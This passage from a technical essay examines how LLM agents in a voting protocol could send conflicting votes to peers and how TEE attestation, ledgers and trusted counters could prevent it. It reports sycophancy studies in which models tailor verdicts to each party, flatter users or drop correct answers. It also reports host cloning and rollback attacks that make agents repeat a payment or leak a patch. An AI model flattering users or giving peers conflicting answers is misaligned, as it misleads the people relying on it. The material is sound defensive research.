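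Qin and colleagues responded by building Vosti, a server whose results matched bit for bit in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used automated tools to prove, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components, that scheduling and caching cannot change the scores. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

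The proof covers one fixed model and deployment. Two serving programs can each be repeatable and still produce different outputs from each other. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses this problem. Cooper and colleagues tackled the related problem of outputs that differ between GPU types by fixing the order of the additions in the model's largest calculations. Greedy outputs then matched across three types of Nvidia GPU in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test set, and differed on a single problem in the twelfth.

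Qin and colleagues define determinism as the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler giving the same output. Once the arithmetic is repeatable, A could therefore vote at any temperature and still send all three peers the same answer, provided that it used the same seed for each. Seed commitment and output verification address how the peers could hold A to that seed.

Neither a fixed seed nor greedy decoding prevents conflicting messages if the context changes. Cooper and colleagues discovered this by accident because the standard prompt template for one of their models, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, and up to 37.6 percent of outputs differed in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences. If B asks for A's vote just before midnight and C asks just after, A may give them opposite answers even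 if it is deterministic.

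## How different prompts yield conflicting messages

In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the outputs changed with the date, a small difference in context that had nothing to do with who was asking. B's and C's conversations with A will usually differ by much more than a date. Suppose A's peers have verified its weights w, the arithmetic repeats exactly, and A uses one seed s for everybody. A still computes F(w, x_B, s) for B and F(w, x_C, s) for C, and these outputs can differ unless x_B and x_C are the same text.

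### One seed, two contexts

Suppose A approves the invoice with probability 0.9 given its conversation with B, but only 0.1 given its conversation with C, in which C mentioned that the invoice looks like a duplicate. If the program samples by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 between the answers and using the seed to pick a point u in it, "approve" covers 0 to 0.9 for B but only 0 to 0.1 for C. A shared seed that yields u = 0.37 both times then gives B an approval and C a rejection. The answers conflict in this way for any u between 0.1 and 0.9, or 80 percent of seeds.

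For a one-token vote with two options, let p_B and p_C be the probabilities of approval in the two contexts. With separate seeds, the votes conflict with probability

p_B(1 − p_C) + p_C(1 − p_B),

and with a shared seed they conflict with probability |p_B − p_C|. The Gumbel method gives the same result, because the seed fixes the noise and the context only moves the threshold that the noise has to cross. At temperature zero, the votes conflict if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, and otherwise they agree.

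| Approval probability for B and for C | Separate seeds | Same seed | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 80% | 100% |

A shared seed therefore helps a good deal when the contexts are nearly equivalent, but hardly at all when they make opposite votes likely. It probably helps less if A reasons at length before voting, and not at all in the scheme that derives the noise from all the text so far.

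Temperature zero can even help a dishonest host. If the weights are public, the host can search offline for prompts that produce opposite votes, just as it could search for seeds. A is then certain to give the same votes when it receives those prompts.

### Where the differences come from

The host can write different instructions for different recipients. It might add a line to B's conversation telling A to favour payment, and a line to C's telling A to oppose it. A dishonest host needs no special skill to do this, because current models argue whichever side they are asked to. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models to argue each side of 220 contested questions. On a scale where 4 means unequivocal support, the replies averaged 3.87 for the requested side. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, relied on the same ability when they had four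 instances of one model discuss a moral dilemma. They used system prompts to assign positions to three of the instances.

Peers who check a fingerprint of A's system prompt would notice a line added there, but not the same line in a user message or a retrieved document. Pradhan and colleagues' models all had the same system prompt, which called the model a helpful assistant, and the request to argue a side came in the user's message. An honest operator may also have good reasons to instruct A differently for different readers, for example to be more cautious with an auditor, and the different instructions could change the result of a close vote.

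A can also send conflicting messages because its peers word their requests differently, even when the host is honest. Suppose B forwards the supplier's confirmation and asks for A's vote. C also asks for A's vote, but mentions that this supplier has billed twice before. Both peers have told A something true, yet A may answer them differently.

A dishonest peer, B, can exploit this by wording its request to draw out an approval that A would not give the others. A then equivocates without any fault in its host or code. Both A and B now deviate from the protocol, and a group of four can tolerate only one such member.

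Memory and tool results can also differ between conversations. For example, A might look up the invoice once for B and again for C, and the supplier might correct the record in between. A might also keep notes on each peer and load only those about the peer it is answering. Both can happen with an honest host, but a dishonest host could also forge a tool result or restore an old memory.

### One model on both sides of a dispute

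Much of the direct evidence that a model gives different people conflicting answers comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a framework that uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In the first version, eight models excused on average 42 percent of the posters whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, though Cheng and colleagues warn that Reddit's verdicts are not a definitive standard. A later version added pairs in which a second post retells the story from the other party's side, and it counts how often a model tells both parties that they are not at fault.

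Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran this test on 1,591 pairs to find out when sycophancy appears during training. They used three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training, and asked for a one-word verdict on each post. The first three columns of figures show the share of pairs in which a model excused both parties. The last column covers a separate set of 2,000 posts, all by people whom Reddit users had judged at fault. It shows the share of those posts in which the final model excused the poster.

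| Model | Both excused: base model | Both excused: after instruction tuning | Both excused: final model | At-fault posters excused: final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 71.0% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that models side with whoever is asking. A program that ignored its input and always printed "not at fault" would score 100 percent. Yang and colleagues say that the base models give almost the same label every time, and the final Tülu 3 comes close to doing so. Its 99.7 percent is therefore little evidence that its answers depend on who is asking. SmolLM3's 60.5 percent is more informative, because that model did find fault with some posters. It also gave no usable verdict on 17 percent of the at-fault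 posts, which the test counts as not sycophantic.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as the user's own message. The first version showed whether a model would find fault when it was not addressing the person concerned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94 percent of posts, but did not express that judgment to the user in 27.7 percent of those cases. For Llama 3.3 the share was 46.3 percent. Changes in the opposite direction were rare, at 4.0 percent for Llama and none for Claude, so random variation cannot explain the pattern.

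Something similar might happen in the payment group if B had submitted the invoice. A could tell C that B's paperwork is inadequate and then leave this out when it answers B. The omission wouldn't contradict what A told C. Some of the changed verdicts are probably omissions too, because Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation only when they presented the post as someone else's story, and they counted a reply to the user as "not at fault" if it didn't imply any wrongdoing. In a protocol, an omission would be closer to a withheld vote than to a conflicting one.

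Li and colleagues also added a line about the user's recent mood to the system prompt, as a stand-in for stored memory. When the line described the user as lonely, the share of withheld judgments rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points across the models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increases ranged from 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. The researchers wrote these lines themselves rather than having a memory system retrieve them, but the result suggests that a single stored remark about a peer could change what A tells it.

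Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested larger commercial models on 1,000 of the paired disputes. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. In the example, a model tells each of them that they were not at fault. Although two people can both be blameless, Reddit users had sided with the original poster in these pairs, and the models had only two labels to choose from.

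DeepSeek-V4-Flash excused both parties in 82.3 percent of pairs when Klem and Peters used its programming interface, but in only 43.0 percent when they used the consumer chat service. ChatGPT-5.3 excused both parties more often in the consumer service, by 24.2 percentage points. Providers may add their own instructions or memory features to consumer services, or route requests differently, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these was responsible. The comparison also does not prove that the same weights were running in both places, which attestation could have settled.

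When a model excuses both parties, it is mostly responding to the two accounts rather than to chance. Klem and Peters submitted each pair to the chat services three times and got the same result all three times in 91.4 percent of cases. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove DeepSeek's tendency to excuse both sides, and it still did so significantly more often through the programming interface than in the chat service.

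### Advice that follows the person asking

In the paired disputes, the whole story changes from one party to the other. Pradhan and colleagues changed much less of the prompt. They first asked each model to choose a side on a question. Then a user asked the same question, said which side they were leaning towards, and asked for help thinking it through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the side the first model had chosen.

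If a is the score when the user leans toward the model's choice and b is the score when the user leans against it, then (a + b)/2 measures the influence of the model's own position, and (a − b)/2 measures the influence of the user's. Pradhan and colleagues report these two quantities for 50 questions of public policy, and adding and subtracting them gives the average scores a and b:

| Model | User leans toward the model's choice | User leans against it | Replies with no verdict |
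|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | +3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | +0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly opposite advice to users who leaned in opposite directions, even though their prompts differed by only one sentence. Grok's answers varied much less on some questions. All six of its replies on whether governments should cancel student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse rarely gave a verdict at all. Tailoring on this scale therefore depends on the model, and a group could test for it before admitting an agent.

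A model with a settled view may still send conflicting messages. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Ministral's internal activations, and it identified the side Ministral itself had chosen with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. Yet Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. Attesting the weights may hold such a preference constant, but it does not make the model express it to everyone.

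The study's scores come from AI judges that nobody has compared with human ratings, and each way of asking had just one English template. More importantly for A, a vote is a forced choice, and the forced-choice prompts did not mention any user's leaning. So the study does not measure how far one peer's stated opinion would move A's vote.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked at an even smaller change in 2,400 requests for romantic advice. They call half of these requests flipped, but the speaker stays the same, unlike in the paired disputes. One version ends with the user unsure whether to stop feeling jealous, and the flipped version ends with the user calling those feelings valid. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash at first gave broadly similar responses to both versions.

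The gap widened after the follow-up question "Are you sure?" Human raters found that GPT-5 Mini initially accepted the user's premise in 87 percent of replies to the unsure version and 78 percent of replies to the confident one, when both were plain statements. After the follow-up, the figures were 65 and 99 percent. If protocol peers have a similar effect, A's answers to B and C may differ more the longer it talks to each separately. The evidence is fairly limited because Choi and colleagues tested only one extra turn, capped replies at 100 tokens, and found that human and AI raters often disagreed about this measure.

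Most of these experiments concern questions of opinion or blame. Votes on factual questions, such as whether an invoice has been paid, might be more stable. In Wang and Koch's study, models shifted toward nearby views on moral dilemmas, but Qwen-3.7-Max did not shift on a small set of factual questions. Smaller models seem less reliable. Yang and colleagues also tested their three final models on mathematical and medical questions, using rebuttals in favor of a wrong answer that sometimes cited an invented paper. The models abandoned a correct answer in 43 to 68 percent of these exchanges.

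### When a tailored answer is equivocation

None of these experiments recorded equivocation. The recipients were simulated users rather than protocol peers, each asked a separate question, and no rule required the model to send them all the same statement. An assistant that helps one person argue for cancelling student debt and another argue against it may be flattering both, but it has not broken a promise to tell them the same thing.

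Defenders of tailored answers can make the same point about the payment group. If B asks A how B should vote, and C asks how C should vote, A can give them opposite advice without equivocating.

Whether conflicting messages count as equivocation depends on whether the protocol called for one statement. In round 7 it did, so opposite votes are equivocation even if A's host was honest, B and C had told A different things, and each vote was reasonable given what A had read. The experiments are relevant because they show how readily a model's answer changes with the reader, but they do not measure how often a voting agent would equivocate. That depends on how the protocol builds A's context. For instance, if A composes its vote once and sends it to everyone, there is no separate context for each recipient.

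For the test to work, the protocol must specify in advance what has to match. It might require identical votes but allow A to explain its vote in more detail to B than to C. It must also identify both the question and the round. If the slot is just "A's reply in round 7", A's operator can argue afterwards that B and C asked different things and got different answers. If the slot is "A's vote on paying this invoice, round 7", the operator can no longer argue this, however B and C phrased their requests.

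The protocol also needs a rule for new evidence. If the supplier corrects the record after A has answered B, A has a good reason to change its vote, but sending the new vote only to C would leave the group with two conflicting votes for one slot. The protocol can instead hold A to its first vote in round 7 and let it send a revised vote to all three peers in round 8.

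## Copies and restarts of an attested agent

A rule that holds A to its first vote in round 7 works only if there is one copy of A, with one record of what it has sent. Attestation does not establish this, because a host can start the same program twice or restart it with an old record.

### Two copies with one measurement

Intel's SGX hardware identifies a running program by its measurement and its developer's identity. Two copies on one machine share both. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges having no mechanism to tell such copies apart. A host can run as many copies as the machine's resources allow.

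Suppose A's host starts two copies, A₁ and A₂, before round 7, and connects B to A₁ and C to A₂. Both attestations succeed, and both copies run the program with the table of votes. A₁ finds no entry for round 7 in its table, so it runs the model, stores an approval and sends it to B. A₂ also finds no entry in its own table, runs the model, stores a rejection and sends it to C. Each copy consistently repeats its stored vote when asked again, so B keeps receiving the approval and C keeps receiving the rejection.

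If a host starts several copies of the agent, the limit of one run per slot applies to each copy separately. The host can then choose among the copies' votes, as if it were redrawing outputs from a single copy.

If each copy generated its own signing key, B and C could notice that the votes they received were signed with different keys. But an operator who wants A to survive a restart has to save the key. SGX programs do this by sealing the key, which means encrypting it under a second key that the hardware derives from the machine and the program's identity. Every copy of A's program on that machine derives the same sealing key, so every copy can decrypt the saved signing key and sign as A.

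Briongos and colleagues explain that the hardware encrypts a running program's memory and prevents a host from assigning those memory pages to another program. A copy can therefore start from A's code and saved files, but not from the contents of A's live memory. A different machine cannot open the sealed file.

### A restart from saved state

A host can also produce the conflict without running two copies at once. Suppose A seals its table at the end of round 6. In round 7 it approves, sends the vote to B and seals the updated table. The host then stops A and restarts it with the file from round 6. The file decrypts and passes every integrity check, because sealing proves that A's program wrote the file but not that it is the latest version. A finds no entry for round 7, runs the model again and sends a rejection to C, while B still has the approval.

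Security researchers call this a rollback attack and call running extra copies a cloning attack. Both fork A's history, splitting it into two versions that each look complete.

Outside TEEs, agent platforms offer copying and rewinding as features. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime in which an operator can start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, with the transcript up to that point. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. One, E2B, saves a cloud machine's files and memory, including running processes, and can start several machines from a single snapshot. Operators use such tools to recover from crashes or to try two approaches. An honest operator who restores A after a crash in the middle of round 7 could therefore cause a conflict by accident.

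An agent restored from a checkpoint often acts differently than it did the first time. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from every run, and repeated the rest of the run three times. In 67.7 percent of the 1,735 runs, a repeat differed in a way that mattered to the task's outcome. The share was about 80 percent for CrewAI, which saves only the agent framework's own state, and about 50 percent for E2B, which takes much fuller snapshots. These were long tasks with many steps, so a one-token vote would probably change less often. But the E2B figure shows that restoring an agent's state faithfully does not make it repeat its earlier choices.

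This matters when a safeguard relies on retries being identical. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. When they restored the agent to a point just before the transfer, it generated a new reference number and the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing rollback protection for TEEs assumes deterministic programs.

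Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy outside the agent that records every irreversible action. If a restored agent attempts the same action, the proxy returns the recorded response. If the agent attempts something different, the proxy blocks it until someone explicitly opens a new branch. This resembles keeping the table of votes where a restart does not affect it. They have not yet built the proxy, and it would rely on a language model to judge whether two actions are the same. For votes, comparing slot numbers would be enough.

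### Seventy-two applications

Designers of TEE software are familiar with rollback but much less so with cloning. Briongos and colleagues analyzed 72 SGX applications, mostly from their design documents, and found 14 that a host could exploit by cloning. Three of those 14 used monotonic counters, which can only go up, to prevent rollback. Another seven never saved their state, so there was nothing to roll back, but a host could still run two copies of the same one. The study did not count attacks that only stop a service from working.

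Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 vulnerable. In a typical case, two clients share a store that should hold one value per key. The host runs two copies of the program and connects one client to each. Both clients attest the program successfully, write different values under the same key, and receive confirmation. Each later reads back its own value. The payment group has the same problem, with "vote, round 7" as the key.

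The three applications with counters show why rollback protection does not prevent cloning. Two copies can start from the same up-to-date saved state, pass the counter check and then diverge. One of the three, BI-SGX, used a machine-wide counter to give each stored item a unique number. Briongos and colleagues describe how two copies could both advance the counter before either read it, then read the same number and attach it to different items. This could happen even though the counter never failed or went backwards, because BI-SGX advanced and read it in separate steps.

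### Counters that reset

A counter kept in A's own TEE memory offers even less protection, because each copy of A has its own counter. A₁ and A₂ each issue the number 7 once, so neither reuses a number, but B and C end up with different votes numbered 7.

Designers are tempted to keep counters in memory because hardware counters are slow. In *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) report that incrementing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds. Their protocol, FastBFT, splits one-time secrets among the replicas so that the primary (the replica that orders requests) can combine their replies with little computation. FastBFT ties each secret to a counter value, so a repeated value would let the primary send conflicting messages to different replicas.

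FastBFT keeps the fast counter in memory and uses the hardware counter only around shutdowns. Before a planned reboot, the TEE increases the hardware counter and saves its new value with the fast counter. After the reboot, it accepts the saved record only if the hardware counter still matches. Startup must also advance the hardware counter so that no record can be used twice. After an unscheduled reboot, the values do not match and the TEE refuses all further requests. The host can therefore disable the replica by forcing such a reboot, but it cannot make the replica reuse a counter value.

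The replica can rejoin once it has collected consistent signed counter values from f + 1 others, at least one of which must be honest. This allows a new attack. Suppose a payment group has three members, A, B and C. A signs an approval for round 7, but its host holds the message back and reboots A. B and C have seen nothing from A since round 6, so both honestly report 6. A's counter resumes from 6, and A signs a rejection for round 7. The host can now send the approval to B and the rejection to C.

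Liu and colleagues close this gap by having replicas refuse to help a primary that has rebooted unexpectedly. It can rejoin only after another replica has replaced it as primary. In the payment group, every member sends its own votes, so the same precaution would apply to all of them. An agent that reboots unexpectedly in round 7 should not take part again until the group has finished that round.

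### ElephantAgent and the continuity of context

A language-model agent has more state to protect than a counter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, describes a host that rolls back an agent's TEE and then feeds it different inputs from those it received the first time. The agent's memory forks into versions that disagree. A₁ might remember a warning about the supplier that A₂ never received, so their votes could conflict even at temperature zero.

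*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol against this. The protocol protects the agent's "contextual state", which consists of the descriptions and permissions of its tools, its standing instructions, its transcript and its managed notes. Contextual state continuity requires that, in every cycle of planning and execution, "the agent acts only on the latest faithfully evolved contextual state".

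The definition of "faithfully evolved" uses an imaginary reference system that runs without interference. It starts from an approved state C₀ and processes the same completed queries as the real system, with the same model outputs and tool results. This yields a series of states C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, with hashes h₀, h₁, h₂. If the real system has completed t queries and gives the agent a state C, the definition requires

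H(C) = h_t,

where H is the hash function. The system may instead stop, and an abandoned cycle adds nothing to the series.

Before each query, a guard inside the agent's TEE hashes the current state and compares the hash with the latest entry in a ledger on other machines. Each request carries a fresh nonce. When the query ends, the guard submits the new state's hash under the next entry number, and the ledger accepts only one entry per number.

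Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol in DeepSeek's agent software. In the rollback test, an organization had withdrawn its approval of an outside code reviewer, and the attacker restored an older memory file that still contained the approval. The unprotected agent sent a confidential patch to the reviewer in all 10 trials. With each of five other defences, the agent sent the patch in 7 to 10 of 10 trials. One of these defences signs every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures. With ElephantAgent, none of the 10 attempts succeeded. Another 140 attacks on the mechanism itself also failed. Coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer in total than with the unprotected agent, after adjusting for variation in the model's speed.

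None of the 140 attacks ran two copies of the agent at once. Jin, Zhang and colleagues instead argue that a copy with the same saved files can use the same ledger, but only one copy can add the next entry, and the other stops at its next check.

That may be too late for round 7, because A₁ and A₂ can both pass the check against the entry for round 6 and then both run the model. In ElephantAgent's workflow, the agent calls its tools before the guard updates the ledger. If A sends votes through a tool, B and C may already hold opposite votes when A₂ fails to add its entry. Jin, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a crash between an external action and the ledger update can cause the agent to repeat the action. The payment group could avoid both problems by holding back each vote until the ledger accepts an entry that includes it.

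The definition of continuity also does not restrict what the model outputs. It treats outputs as permitted nondeterminism, so the reference system copies whatever the real model produced. Whether A samples an approval or a rejection, the next faithful state contains that output. A transcript in which A approves to B and rejects to C is also a faithful state, provided A really sent both messages. Because an abandoned cycle leaves no entry, a host that wants a different output can crash A before the update and run the query again.

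ElephantAgent therefore keeps A's history fixed, which removes a major source of differing contexts. A can still sample different outputs from that history, and ElephantAgent does not require it to tell every peer the same thing.

### What each remedy asks peers to trust

Several remedies aim to ensure that only one history counts as A's. Besides ledgers like ElephantAgent's, Allen and colleagues point to ROTE and Narrator, in which TEEs on different machines track one another's counters and a quorum (a large enough group of them) confirms the latest value. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a toolkit that relies on a single device instead. Trusted firmware limits how many copies of a program can run, one by default, and includes the limit in the attestation. A simpler option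 is to register one signing key for each running instance.

| Remedy | How it blocks a second history | What the peers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger on other machines (Jin, Zhang and colleagues) | The ledger accepts one entry per number | A's TEE, plus the TEEs and software that run the ledger |
| Quorum of other machines (ROTE, Narrator) | Enough machines confirm A's latest counter value | That enough of those machines are sound and reachable |
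| Firmware limit (Wilde and colleagues) | The firmware refuses to start a second copy | The firmware and hardware of A's device |
| One registered key per instance | Peers reject votes signed with any other key | A's TEE, plus a list of keys that is the same for everyone |

The value of a ledger depends on who runs it. In the ElephantAgent experiments, five ledger nodes shared two rented machines in one cloud provider's data center. If A's host also ran the ledger machines, physical attacks like those that produced forged attestations could defeat both the attestation and the ledger. A public blockchain would spread trust across more parties, but Allen and colleagues report that TEEs are often connected to blockchains in flawed ways, and that doing it correctly may slow the system considerably.

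B, C and D could also act as the quorum themselves. Briongos and colleagues note that clients who trust one another can defeat cloning by sharing what each has seen. But if B and C must compare A's votes before acting on them, they need an extra round of messages, and non-equivocation was supposed to make much of that work unnecessary. For remedies that rely on outside parties, Briongos and colleagues warn that a host may be able to clone the protective system itself during setup, unless a trusted administrator or a blockchain oversees that step.

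Keyfort needs no other machines while it runs, but its firmware counts only the copies on its own device. A host with two devices could run one copy of A on each, so the group would also have to register which device is A's. Keyfort is designed for cars and small connected devices rather than the servers that run large language models, and Wilde and colleagues tested it with programs whose saved state was measured in kilobytes.

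Registering a key for each instance may suit the payment group best. When A starts, it generates a key pair in its TEE's memory and never saves the private key. The group checks the attestation report that contains the public key and adds that key to its list. Any other copy of A has a different key, so its votes do not count. All the members must hold the same list. Otherwise, the host could register A₁ with B and A₂ with C, and the two copies could again send conflicting votes. The members need to agree on the list only when an instance joins, which happens much less often than voting.

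The drawback is that A loses its key whenever it restarts, so it has to register again. The group must also refuse the new key until the group has finished any round in which the old instance might have voted, just as FastBFT's replicas reject a rebooted primary. In return, the table of votes no longer needs protected storage. If the key and the table exist only in live memory, and the hardware prevents the host from copying or restoring that memory, any instance that holds A's key also holds its table of votes.

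## The case that binding each message to a counter is enough

The table of votes and the registered key limit A to one vote per round without restricting how its model chooses that vote. Long before anyone ran language models in TEEs, designers of fault-tolerant systems proposed protecting messages without protecting the computation that produced them. On this view, A's peers need only a small trusted device that numbers and signs A's votes. The model, its prompt and its seed can stay on ordinary hardware under the host's control.

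### From a trusted log to a trusted counter

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, conceded that trusting a whole system, from the application to the network, would trivially solve the problem, but they considered this impractical. They proposed A2M, a trusted log attached to an otherwise untrusted machine. The machine can append an entry, which receives the next number, and it can skip numbers or discard old entries, but it cannot replace an entry. A peer can ask what entry 7 contains or which entry is the latest, and A2M signs the answer together with the peer's nonce so that the machine cannot pass off an old answer as new.

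If the protocol reserves entry 7 for "vote, round 7", A can commit to only one vote for that round. B and C can rely on this without contacting each other.

Chun and colleagues added A2M to PBFT, a Byzantine agreement protocol that needs four members to tolerate one fault. One version needs only three members, and in tests with a file server it was about 4 percent slower than ordinary PBFT. Another version keeps four members and prevents conflicting results even when two are faulty, although it may then stop making progress. They suggest the four-member version for uses such as high-volume banking, where a delay does less harm than a wrong transaction.

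*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) showed that the trusted part can be even smaller. The log can sit on an untrusted disk as long as a trusted device signs each entry with a number it never reuses. This device, which the paper calls a trinket, holds little more than a counter and a key. It does not inspect the computer it serves, so it can connect through an ordinary USB port.

They also argue that the device cannot be much simpler. To sign n messages safely, it needs at least log₂(n) bits of memory, or about 20 bits for a million messages. With less memory, it would have to sign two different messages from the same internal state, so it would have no record of the first when it signed the second.

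### The TrInc call

To get a signature, the host calls Attest(i, c′, h), where i identifies a counter, c′ is the number the host wants, and h is the hash of the message. Let c be the counter's current value. If c′ is lower than c, the call fails. Otherwise the trinket signs the record

(c, c′, h)

together with its own identity and the counter's, and moves the counter to c′. Ben-David and Nayak use a simplified call that returns the previous number, the new number and the message, and succeeds only if the new number is higher than every number used before.

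The original call also succeeds when c′ equals c. A can use this to prove its counter's current value by getting a signature on a peer's nonce without advancing the counter. The host can obtain any number of these status records, with any hash, so B and C must never accept one as a vote. They can recognize a status record because its two numbers are equal.

A record whose numbers differ covers every number from c + 1 through c′. For example, (6, 7, h) covers only 7, while (4, 7, h) covers 5, 6 and 7. Because the counter never goes down, no two records from the same counter cover the same number.

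### One vote for everybody

With a trinket attached to its machine, A could vote in round 7 as follows:

1. Run the model once and save the resulting vote to disk.
2. Hash the text "vote on paying this invoice, round 7: approve" and ask the trinket to bind the hash to the number 7.
3. Send the same text and the same signed record to B, C and D.

Each peer checks that the record comes from the trinket and counter registered for A's votes, that the new number is 7, that the previous number is lower, and that the hash matches the text. The counter's identity matters because a host can create new counters at will, although a new counter never reuses an old one's identity.

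Suppose that B accepts a message m for round 7 and C accepts m′. Both records then cover the number 7. One counter cannot produce two different records that cover the same number, so B and C hold the same record, which contains a single hash h. Since nobody can find two texts with the same hash, m = m′, as non-equivocation requires.

The argument does not depend on the weights, the context or the seed in m = F(w, x, s). The model can still produce conflicting votes, but B and C cannot accept different ones, even if the host writes a different prompt for each peer, chooses every seed, or replaces the model entirely.

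Levin and colleagues compare TrInc with PeerReview, a system in which witnesses rerun each participant's program to look for misbehavior. PeerReview works only for deterministic programs. A2M and TrInc don't require determinism, which is a particular advantage for language models. They also don't require peers to exchange extra messages to compare what each received.

The counter requires an honest program to compose its vote only once. If A called the model separately for B and C and got different votes, the trinket would not bind the second vote to round 7, and C would receive nothing it could use. After a timeout, A should resend its saved vote instead of running the model again.

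A power failure can cause a similar problem. If the power fails after the counter advances but before A saves the signed record, A can no longer prove what it said. Each trinket therefore keeps a short list of its latest records. But these records contain only the hash of the message, and a language model may not produce the same text again, so A should save its vote before it calls the trinket. A could recover a vote of just "approve" or "reject" by trying both against the hash, but it could probably not reconstruct several paragraphs of reasons.

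### The gap problem

Numbering the messages is not enough if the peers check only that A's trinket signed each message under a new number. Suppose A's host binds "round 7: approve" to the number 7 and sends it to B, then binds "round 7: reject" to the number 8 and sends that to C. The trinket has used each number once, and both signatures are valid, but B and C hold opposite votes for the same round.

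Levin and colleagues warn designers about this kind of mistake with an example from BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users trade pieces of a file. Suppose a user signs a list of the pieces it has received, along with their count. After receiving piece a, it reports a one-piece list containing a. After receiving b and c, it reports a two-piece list containing only b and c. The user has never signed two lists with the same count, yet it has hidden piece a. The remedy in this case is to include the latest piece received in each signed statement.

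One of the two general solutions Bessani and colleagues describe is to require an unbroken sequence, so that C does not process message 8 until it has seen message 7. If the host sends C both messages, C accepts the approval, just as B did, and then has proof that A contradicted itself. If the host withholds message 7, C stops processing A's messages and never accepts the rejection. Either way, B and C do not accept different votes.

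The previous number in a TrInc record shows C whether a missing message exists. The record (7, 8, h) indicates that the host has already used the number 7 for something. The record (6, 8, h) proves that the host skipped 7, so C has nothing to wait for.

The drawback is that every peer has to receive everything A signs with that counter. In round 6, A asked B for the invoice and C for the exchange rate. If these requests shared a counter with the votes, C would also need to see the request to B. A separate counter for votes avoids this. Long histories also take up memory. *uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) limits this by guaranteeing delivery of only a sender's most recent messages, and uses summaries to let a receiver continue despite gaps in its history.

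Detection can also come late. In an example from Bessani and colleagues, the conflicting statements are numbered 47 and 55. A peer that has seen number 47 can keep working with the sender up to number 54 before it finds out that the sender is faulty.

The other solution ties the number to the slot, as in the trinket example above. The peers agree in advance that a vote for round 7 must carry the number 7. B and C can then each check and accept a vote without looking at anything else A has signed. C would discard "round 7: reject" because it carries the number 8.

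Binding each message to a counter requires more careful protocol rules. A counter that has reached 7 cannot sign a late vote for round 6. If a protocol has several kinds of votes in each round, a round number alone does not identify the slot. Hybster, one of the systems that Bessani and colleagues discuss, instead builds each identifier from details such as the sender, sequence number and protocol phase.

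The rules must also cover abstentions. *SoK* reports that Tendermint treats a validator as double-signing if it votes for a block and also casts an empty vote in the same step. In the payment group, an abstention should likewise use up A's slot. Otherwise, the host could tell B that A approves and tell C that A has no opinion.

For short votes in numbered rounds, tying the counter number to the slot is probably the better choice, because peers have very little to check and A's other conversations can stay private.

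### Why the counter also needs signatures

A counter can reduce the number of participants that a group needs, but only if peers can forward A's vote and prove that it came from A. Clement and colleagues show why using reliable broadcast, a task in which one sender gives a message to a group. If the sender is correct, every correct participant must eventually deliver its message, meaning accept it as final. If the sender is faulty, the correct participants may deliver nothing, but if one of them delivers a message, all of them must deliver the same one.

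When messages may take arbitrarily long, reliable broadcast normally requires n ≥ 3f + 1. To prove that signatures alone do not lower this bound, Clement and colleagues assume that some protocol works with n = 3f and derive a contradiction. They divide the participants into groups A, B and C, each with f members, and put the sender in group A. With f = 1, these are simply the agents A, B and C. They then consider three runs of the protocol:

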